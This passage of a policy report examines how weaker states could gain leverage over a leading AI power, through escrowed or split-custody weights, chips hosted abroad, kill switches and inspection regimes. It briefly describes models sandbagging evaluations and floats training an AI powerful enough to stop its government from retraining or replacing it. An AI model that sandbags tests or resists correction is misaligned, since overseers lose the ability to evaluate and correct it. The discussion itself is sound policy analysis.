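- Would the concession still bind when a successor model appears? Developers replace their models within months, so a right over one named model soon loses most of its value.

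### Votes, vetoes and joint projects

A seat on a governing board gives its holder information and a chance to object. A vote is worth more if the other members can outvote the leader, as Intelsat's members eventually could. A veto can stop a decision only if its holder can enforce it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies pay for frontier AI together, because the largest computing clusters may soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which allies joined in three tiers. Those that contributed more received more technology and earlier access to the aircraft.

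Under this plan, the allies would have little formal control. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by funding, but each could produce gridlock or leave the US government outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make decisions itself after notifying or consulting the allies. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them.

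The allies could still object or leave. But an ally that left after helping to pay for a cluster could not take the cluster with it, so the threat to leave is strongest before the money is spent. Belfield proposes funding the project in stages, deciding every one or two years whether to build the next cluster. The allies could then bargain again over each generation of models, for as long as Washington needed their money or chips.

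The allies would lose some of this leverage if the project succeeded. In a later stage, chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership for a time. The allies would then be sending data centres in the United States the hardware they needed for any project of their own.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project, without the United States or China, in which mid-sized economies would pool their computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models. The members would have a model that nobody in Washington could switch off, even though the leader would have conceded nothing.

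A member's control would depend on where the model ran. The project would have fewer main facilities than members, and the blueprint leaves open whether members would receive licences or use a model run by a central body. If a central body ran the model, a country without a facility would depend on the host much as it now depends on the United States. A licence that included a copy of the weights would avoid this dependence.

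The project would also need American chips. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Washington could not easily switch off chips already installed there, but it could block sales of the next generation, and the project would fall behind.

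The blueprint is probably too optimistic about cost. It projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht estimated that a competitive allied model would cost about $500 billion over four years. The estimates cover different things, since a developer needs several training runs and a lot of other research, but the gap is too wide for a finance ministry to ignore. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that their projection method is unreliable.

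They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have spent their careers in California and may not want to leave.

### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power and received rights over its technology in return. It has invested $13 billion since 2019, and its 27% stake was worth $135 billion in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. OpenAI told investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

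The Decoder reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI previously guaranteed its rights to the technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI, though this changed recently. Microsoft could therefore have lost those rights just as they became most valuable. A weaker party should avoid such a clause, because it releases the leader from its obligations at about the time the leader stops needing its partner.

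On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their AGI terms were unchanged. Two months later they announced an agreement that, as Willison (2026) reads it, ended those terms. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft worried that this would violate its contract with OpenAI. Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

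The terms Microsoft (2026) published give it a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of technical progress. But the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Both sides seem to have had bargaining power, since Microsoft could have contested the Amazon deal and OpenAI had found other suppliers and investors.

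Microsoft has a stronger position than an ordinary customer. Its licence is not tied to one named model, so it should cover successors until it expires. Models that OpenAI sells through Microsoft's cloud also run on Microsoft's machines, which makes a sudden cut-off harder. If OpenAI broke the contract, Microsoft could sue.

An allied government with the same licence would be less secure, because an American export order could override it.

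### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a more conventional one. Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, says the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

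The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because OpenAI needed their approval to restructure, and needed it quickly. RCR Wireless' *Microsoft, OpenAI sign deal to enable restructuring* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI risked losing billions of dollars in funding if it did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. In October, Delaware issued a statement of no objection. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that he had obtained concessions and would not oppose the plan in court.

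OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Mondaq reports that only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the company must put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests. OpenAI must also tell Delaware in advance about major changes to its governance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a new product.

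These powers apply to the company as a whole, so they continue when it builds a new model. But a power to stop releases may not cover a model that OpenAI uses only for its own research, which could be its most important model during an intelligence explosion.

The committee must also be willing to use its power. After a year, at least two members of the nonprofit's board must not be on the company's board, but the others can sit on both and would then be supervising themselves. One critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond to questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

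The attorneys general are a more independent check, since they can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms. They negotiated those terms while they could still block the restructuring. Foreign governments could also bargain while they still have leverage, but they would need another way to enforce an agreement.

A leader could also give more power to one of its own institutions. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before using force against another state. The wording would matter because AI weapons might finish an attack within hours without any soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week, so it would not have applied to such an attack. Other countries would also have to rely on Congress to defend their interests.

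### A copy in escrow

In weight escrow, the leader deposits a copy of a model with a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions. For example, an ally might receive the copy if the leader cut off the ally's access. This protects the ally's supply of AI but does not restrain the leader, which still has its own copy.

The agreement must settle who decides whether the conditions for release have been met. If the leader has to agree, it can block the release. The third party holding the weights must also be outside the leader's jurisdiction. A company in the United States would have to obey an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, even if its contract required it to release the weights.

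An ally could avoid both problems by holding a copy of the weights from the start. Belfield suggests that his partnership could transfer weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member state. These licensees would adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it, while inspectors checked that nobody copied it or gave it dangerous abilities. He compares this to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations abroad, but a power station needs more fuel over time, whereas a model can run indefinitely.

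To run the model, the ally needs enough chips under its own control. A government with a copy of the weights but no spare computing power would have to rent chips, perhaps from the same American companies that had cut it off. The ally would also need engineers who could keep the system working without the developer's help.

The copy also becomes outdated. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a year-old copy can handle tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest model can. When the newest model can complete a task that takes a person 16 hours, the copy can manage only two-hour tasks. That might be enough to keep a hospital's software running, but not to defend against an attacker with the newest model.

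Regular deposits would reduce the gap. A three-month-old copy would be behind by a factor of about 1.7 in task length, or by a factor of eight if progress accelerated until task length doubled every month.

The leader could break a promise to deposit future models, but an ally would know within weeks if it missed a deposit. The ally could ship each batch of chips only after receiving the latest model. This would work only while the leader needed the chips, so the ally would have to respond to the first missed deposit.

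A leader may have good reasons to refuse to share a copy of its model's weights. Each copy gives thieves another target, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A country asking for a copy therefore needs to show that it can keep the weights secure.

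### A key in several hands

Split custody is meant to prevent anyone, including the leader, from running a model alone. The parties encrypt the weights and divide the key so that, for example, any three of five holders can reconstruct it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way of doing this in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the secret key is 7, and the parties hide it as the height at x = 0 of the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². Each of the five holders receives one of the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.

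The holders of the first three parts can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three holders could use a similar formula. Two holders cannot recover it, because a parabola can pass through their two points and any height at x = 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents two holders from learning anything about the key from their parts.

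The number of parts required determines how easily the holders can block one another.

| Parts needed to run the model, out of five | Holders who must refuse in order to block it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

If running the model requires three of five parts and the leader holds one, the leader must persuade two other holders. Three of the other four could also run the model without the leader. But if the US government, an American developer and an ally afraid to refuse Washington each held a part, the leader would effectively have all three it needed. Requiring all five parts would give every holder a veto, but losing a single part would make the model permanently unusable.

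Joint control of a model's weights fails if anyone has an unencrypted copy, and the leader normally does because it trained the model in its own data centre. Even if the leader deleted that copy, other countries would find it hard to confirm that no more existed. Joint control would be convincing only if it began before training, so that the leader never had the complete weights in a usable form.

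The holders also need a secure place to use the key. If they reconstruct it on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy both the key and the decrypted weights. They would need chips that could run the model without revealing either. Patell and Guest discuss proposed tamper-resistant controls built into AI hardware, but report that the technology might take several years to develop.

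Finally, the leader could bypass the shared model by training a better one. Split custody therefore has to cover all successor models, or the computing clusters where the leader would train them.

### Chips on another state's territory

Patell and Guest propose that the United States put many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States then tried to destroy a rival state, the host government could cut power to the chips, seize them or destroy them.

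Chips have an advantage over money as a deposit. An aggressive government could wait until it got its money back and then attack, but chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owner could still use them. Alternatively, the United States could recover its deposit a fixed time after its AI reached an agreed level, giving other countries a limited period to catch up or negotiate.

A deposit large enough to deter the leader may be more than Washington would hand over. To keep the deposit a deterrent as AI makes the country richer, Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

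If the host can weaken the leader by taking its chips, the share of the leader's compute that others can take matters more than the chips' price. A leader that loses much of its compute may be unable to achieve dominance.

Suppose 40% of the leader's compute is abroad, and its total is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the host destroys those chips but deliveries to the leader's own data centres continue as planned, the leader recovers its previous total in between four and five months. If suppliers also stop deliveries that day, the leader stays at 60% of its previous total. After a year, it has 24% of the compute it had planned, compared with 40% if suppliers stop deliveries but the host destroys nothing. Hosts and chip suppliers therefore have much more leverage if they act together.

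The agreement should specify a share of the leader's total compute instead of a number of chips. If all new chips went to the United States, the 40% abroad would fall to 16% of the total after one year and about 6% after two. A fixed share would also keep the concession from becoming obsolete when the leader switched to a new model.

A host country's leverage also depends on what the chips are used for. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that companies benefit from answering requests near their users but can train models almost anywhere. If the leader kept its training and research at home, a host could interrupt AI services, perhaps mainly for its own region, but might not slow development of the next model.

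The United States might also try to recover its chips by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw a US attack on another country. The United States would then have to attack both countries at once, which is harder. But the host would need to recognise the attack in time and be willing to make an enemy of a country that had just started a war.

Seizing the building also does not guarantee the host a working AI system, because the leader might first delete the weights remotely or lock the chips. The host could still keep the leader from using the machines, but to use them itself it would need its own copy of the weights and control over the software.

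Some countries may acquire this kind of leverage through ordinary commercial deals. Slow grid connections and local opposition are making data centres harder to build in the United States. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions, and that moving the facilities later would be expensive. A weaker party would want that leverage, but the prospect of it also gives Washington a reason to keep its most important facilities at home.

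A country that accepts American chips as protection against the United States may also become a target for America's enemies. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

### Kill switches on American soil

The allied kill switch would let other countries destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Forethought regards it as a demand to make at a late stage, after governments have understood the strategic importance of AI. A related idea is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

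The allies could in principle use the switch without American consent, but it would be on American territory. The United States could disconnect it, guard the site or build another data centre without one. The allies would need warning of any such move and another way to respond. Their control over chips on their own soil would be more secure.

They might also hesitate to use the switch. Destroying American data centres could start a war and would end any hope of regaining the AI services they wanted. Washington might therefore restrict their access a little at a time and expect them to tolerate each step.

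Patell and Guest discuss a mechanism that would not depend on such a decision. If it detected an American first strike, it would automatically cut power to important military data centres or lock other valuable systems. The lock could be temporary, so the penalty need not be total destruction.

Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious violation, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. This prevented Iran's supporters on the Council from blocking the penalty with a veto.

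An automatic switch would make the threat more believable, but it could also act on false information. An enemy might fake an American attack to make the United States disable its own defences. If someone could cancel the penalty, a mistake would do less harm, but a dominant United States might force that person to cancel a justified penalty. The mechanism could also treat building data centres without a switch as a violation, if it could detect them.

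### Models that refuse to attack other states

The other arrangements give weaker parties something to take away from the leader. The second stage of Forethought's plan would instead have the leader's AI refuse to help the leader conquer them. If the leader could dominate other countries only with its AI's help, and no model would provide that help, the leader would be unable to break its promise.

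A modest version is possible now. Developers write model specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave, and train their models to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest adding a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. The government could publish the rules for changing the specification, audit any removal of this requirement and restrict access to models without it.

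These steps would make a change slower and more embarrassing, but would not prevent it. A leader with the weights could retrain the model to cooperate, so other countries would have to rule out both secret models and changes to the model they had examined.

A truly binding version would need an AI powerful enough to stop the government from retraining or replacing it. Forethought compares checking whether an AI has that power to predicting who would win a civil war, since inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could together defeat the AI.

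The United States would give up control to an AI, including the ability to correct the AI's mistakes, to reassure governments that could offer much less in return. Those governments would also rely on an AI they could not correct.

The AI might protect the allies' independence without giving them a share of the benefits. A leader could respect their borders and still charge whatever it liked for advanced technology. Forethought therefore also suggests training superintelligence to ensure equal access to frontier AI. This would give the allies more of what they want, but the AI would have to enforce an economic policy against its own government's wishes.

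A narrower restriction may be easier to agree on. Patell and Guest consider weapons that work only in response to an attack, but either side might deceive the system that decides whether an attack has happened. Limiting where a weapon can operate is simpler, because the weapon only has to determine its own location. Other states would still need proof that nobody could remove the limit, and that the American weapons without it were too few for a successful attack.

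Forethought thinks a transfer of power to AI would probably be gradual, with no clear point after which humans could no longer take it back. The weaker parties would then have no obvious time to safely give up their other leverage. If they stopped supplying chips or disbanded their forces too early, the United States might still be able to retrain the AI, but if they waited for certainty, they might have little left to offer before the restriction became binding.

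## Inspection rights and what they can verify

An inspection right is a standing right to examine data centres, chips, models or records without asking the leader's permission each time. A weaker party can use it to find out what the leader is doing or to check another concession. For example, if the leader keeps 40% of its chips abroad as a guarantee, other countries still need to count the other 60%. Similarly, split custody of a model's weights is worthless if the leader has secretly kept its own copy.

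### What an inspector can examine

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with detailed inspection rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce it. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A weaker party that did not want a halt could use the same inspections to verify compliance with a more modest agreement.

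MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier verification work divides the problem into where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Evidence about each of these supports a different claim.

| What the inspector examines | Claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | The leader has this much compute in these places | What the chips are doing |
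| Power use, heat and network traffic | The chips are idle, or about as busy as the operator declared | Which model they are training or running |
| Training code, data and logs | A declared training run followed the rules | Whether there were other runs |
| The model itself | The model can or cannot do certain things under test | Abilities that the tests did not bring out |

The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Governments would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

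Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by rerunning some of the work its operator had declared and comparing the results. They could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would largely prevent training.

It is harder to check what a finished model is doing. A leader could extend its lead by having its models do AI research, and the chips they run on might appear to be serving ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement soon became outdated. A year later, Anthropic rated its own models as leading 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

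Testing a model directly has limits too, because the model may deliberately perform badly, which is known as sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the open challenges in evaluating models.

### Known systems and hidden ones

An inspector at a declared data centre can return, ask for more records and compare them with electricity meter readings. Inspections could also uncover a hidden data centre, but no number of clean inspections would prove that a country has none, because inspectors would have to rule out every place it could be.

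The difficulty of finding a hidden cluster depends on its size. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of each size, and how long that cluster would need for two training runs if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips | How easy it is to find | Time for 10²⁴ calculations | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
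| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |

A small hidden cluster could break MIRI's ban but would take years to train a much larger model. A weaker party that fears a secret model that matches the leader's best public ones should therefore look for clusters of thousands of chips. Satellites can often spot the largest sites by their substations and waste heat. Sales records help find smaller ones, since even a secret government programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

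This advantage will shrink if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years about 370 chips could do what 10,000 can do now. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

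Interviews and whistleblowers can also provide evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Their draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. They also want governments to start tracking chips soon, because large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear as governments recognise the stakes.

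If evidence pointed to a hidden site, a country could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the coalition's council calling for one, up to 20 times a year. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

MIRI's draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote against it. A middle power should prefer the Convention's rule, because under MIRI's draft it could request an inspection of an American site but could not obtain one without US consent.

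### Why an honest leader might refuse

A leader may refuse inspectors even if it is not cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections must be intrusive enough to reveal cheating without making the inspected state too easy to attack or coerce. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers had more success with limits on large warships, which they could check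 by spying.

Suppose an arms control deal would save two states 20 units between them. If one state could learn enough from inspections to gain 25 at the other's expense, it would need at least 25 from the deal to keep to it. The deal saves only 20, so the other state keeps the inspectors out. If what the first state learned were worth only 5, both states could still gain from the deal.

A register of AI data centres is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because other countries could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement, but the leader would see it as a danger. Inspectors might also learn training methods that a rival could copy, or discover how the armed forces use AI.

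The trade-off should be milder between allies. The Netherlands would not use an inspection to plan an attack on an American data centre, although a spy could steal what a Dutch inspector had learned there. An ally may therefore get access that the United States would refuse to China.

Politics can also make governments more willing to cooperate. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible between adversaries.

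### Checking without seeing the secrets

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check compliance while revealing little else about the leader's work. The leader would install simple verification devices in its data centres. Both sides would also set up a separate data centre and examine its machines and software, so neither had to trust the other's equipment. This centre could process the leader's secret records and reveal only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run had stayed below the limit.

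Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify, at scale, rules about what data centres compute, but could within about five years with hard work. They expect verification of rules on AI weapons, which is very limited today, to remain limited even then. States can already verify that members of a joint project are not misusing pooled resources, which is one advantage of the multinational projects that some middle powers might prefer.

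Controls built into chips might eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government afraid of getting caught. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for verification methods that are not yet ready. But inspectors inside a data centre are more likely to see its secrets, so a leader has most reason to refuse the methods available today. A weaker party that wants inspections soon may have to start with counting chips and metering power.

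Even the better methods need much more testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, warns that combining methods badly could create new weaknesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the inspectors.

### The inspection rights that exist now

The European Commission has the strongest of the new powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. It can do so to check compliance when a developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission chooses the evaluators, who may be independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

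If the evaluators find a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine, though it could escape the Act by leaving the European market.

The Act does not cover purely military AI, and it may not cover models that a developer uses only for its own research. Even for models on sale, Tran (2026) warns in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, companies can block or delay disclosure by claiming trade secrets, because the Act allows only "strictly necessary" disclosure and does not define the term.

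Evaluators working inside a company could see much more, including its unreleased models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

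These are still pledges, so each company decides whom to let in and can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause development. No law requires a company to act on what the evaluators find. The arrangement would be more useful to outsiders if the evaluators could report directly to several governments and the company could dismiss them only with those governments' consent.

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). If each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts, it can replace an auditor it dislikes.

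The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a bad audit may have no consequences. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026) and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). The accord gives America's allies no right to inspect anything.

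### What a warning is worth

An inspector can report that the leader is breaking an agreement but cannot stop it. Coe and Vaynman's model helps to show how much depends on the response. In a deal that relies on spying alone, a state will not arm in secret if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. Inspections help by raising τ. S is the most the state can lose if the deal ends, G is how much better off it would be after succeeding than after being punished, k is the cost of the programme, and δ is the discount factor.

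Suppose a cheater's programme costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, and detection would end a deal worth 20 to the cheater. Ignoring discounting, if success is worth 100, the expected gain from cheating is 9, and a 39% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If success is worth 1,000, the expected gain is 99, and even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the cheater has only 20 to lose.

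Faster responses can solve this problem. If other countries could react ten times sooner, the programme might have only a 1% chance of succeeding first, at a cost of 0.1. The expected gain from cheating would fall to 9.9, and a 49% chance of detection in each shorter period would be enough to deter it. Because a decisive lead would be so valuable, inspectors would have to detect cheating quickly, and other countries would have to respond just as quickly.

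MIRI's draft might be too slow. It gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, whereas 10,000 hidden chips could finish a banned training run in 28 hours. Any country could act sooner in an emergency, but the draft's strongest responses are cyberattacks and military strikes, neither of which middle powers could credibly threaten against the United States.

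The leader could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and training on chips it already had. The draft would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and to surrender or disable its chips, but a state determined to leave might do neither. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and other governments failed to stop it despite more than three years' warning. Scher and colleagues suggest that kill switches or chips in third countries could make withdrawal harder, but these would give other countries control as well as information.

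Early warning from inspections can make suppliers' existing leverage last longer. A chip embargo does more damage the longer it lasts, so suppliers that learn of a dangerous project six months sooner can do much more to slow it. Without inspections, they must either stop selling on suspicion alone, at great cost to themselves, or wait until the leader no longer needs them.

Inspections would let suppliers keep trading as long as the evidence was reassuring. They would also make a secret project less attractive to a leader that expected suppliers to act on the findings. If the leader expelled the inspectors, suppliers could treat that as a warning.

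For this to work, the suppliers need to agree beforehand which findings would trigger an embargo. Washington was able to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release because it already had the legal power. If a group of allies started debating its response only after a bad report, it could lose most of the time the inspectors had gained.

### Middle powers as certifiers

The United States and China might each accept a third country's inspectors more readily than the other's. Tran argues that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI, technically capable states with ties to both, such as South Korea, Singapore and India, can act as certifiers. Tran expects influence to shift to whoever runs the audits and certification schemes, because even full access to a model's weights may not be enough to explain its behaviour.

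Britain already has some of the expertise that verification requires. According to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post by the blogger tomsmilton, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The post argues that the country should specialise in verification. A middle power could also host the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

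A country that certified AI systems would learn early about the leader's progress, and might gain some leverage if a deal depended on its approval. But it would have little power over the United States or China if they could easily replace it. Beijing might not trust Britain or South Korea, both American allies, and Washington could punish an unwelcome report by withholding chips or intelligence. A panel from several countries would be harder to intimidate, but more people would then know the secrets that made the leader reluctant to admit inspectors.

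## How long the leverage lasts

A warning from inspectors is useful only while someone can still act on it. A chip supplier, a research team and a nuclear power can each hurt the leader in a different way, so their leverage lasts for different lengths of time. The weaker parties therefore face several deadlines, and can miss one but still have time to meet another.

To find its deadline, a weaker party has to estimate how long the leader would take to replace what the party supplies and how long the leader could go without it before suffering real damage. It then has to compare both with the time left before the leader gains a decisive lead, if that ever happens. For example, a supplier that would take ten years to replace has almost no leverage if a decisive lead is one year away and the leader would barely notice the supplier's absence for the first two years.

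### How far behind the followers are

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated this from its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An 8-point gap could therefore mean four months or more than eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

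Leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in July 2026, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open model in the study, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

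AISI has few simulations like the network attack, so it treats that result as weaker evidence. But long tasks may be the better guide here, since an AI must work for a long time without help to speed up research. The narrowing may also have stopped. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show a trend.

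In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind American models. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model appeared only two months behind.

The difference comes largely from tests that developers cannot prepare for. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private software test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on LessWrong, similarly found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

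Other estimates fall between these. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts the U.S. lead at roughly seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half.

Not everyone accepts that the gap is this wide. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), an October article from Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that China is closing it rapidly, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's best model in July at a fraction of the cost. The magazine also had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee business. The test showed large differences in price, but it could hardly show a difference in ability because most of the models made no functional errors. CAISI's preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's cyber skills has a wide margin of error because it is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

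By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) had reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. A lead of about seven months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, though four or nine would also fit some of the evidence.

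### Followers learn from the leader

Chinese developers progress faster because they can follow American companies. Besides distilling American models, they can copy methods that those companies have already shown to work, and buy similar training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way.

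The leader can therefore extend its lead without speeding up its research. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from. ChinaTalk uses this to argue that the United States could regulate its own developers without losing to China. A longer lead would also reduce the weaker parties' leverage, because a chip supplier's threat is strongest when the race is close, and an ally that turned to China would get a model twice as out of date.

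Chinese companies would struggle to make up the difference with hardware, because the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours.

### When a short lag becomes a long one

If a follower is four months behind, it will reach the leader's present level in four months. How far ahead the leader is by then depends on how fast the leader's research is going.

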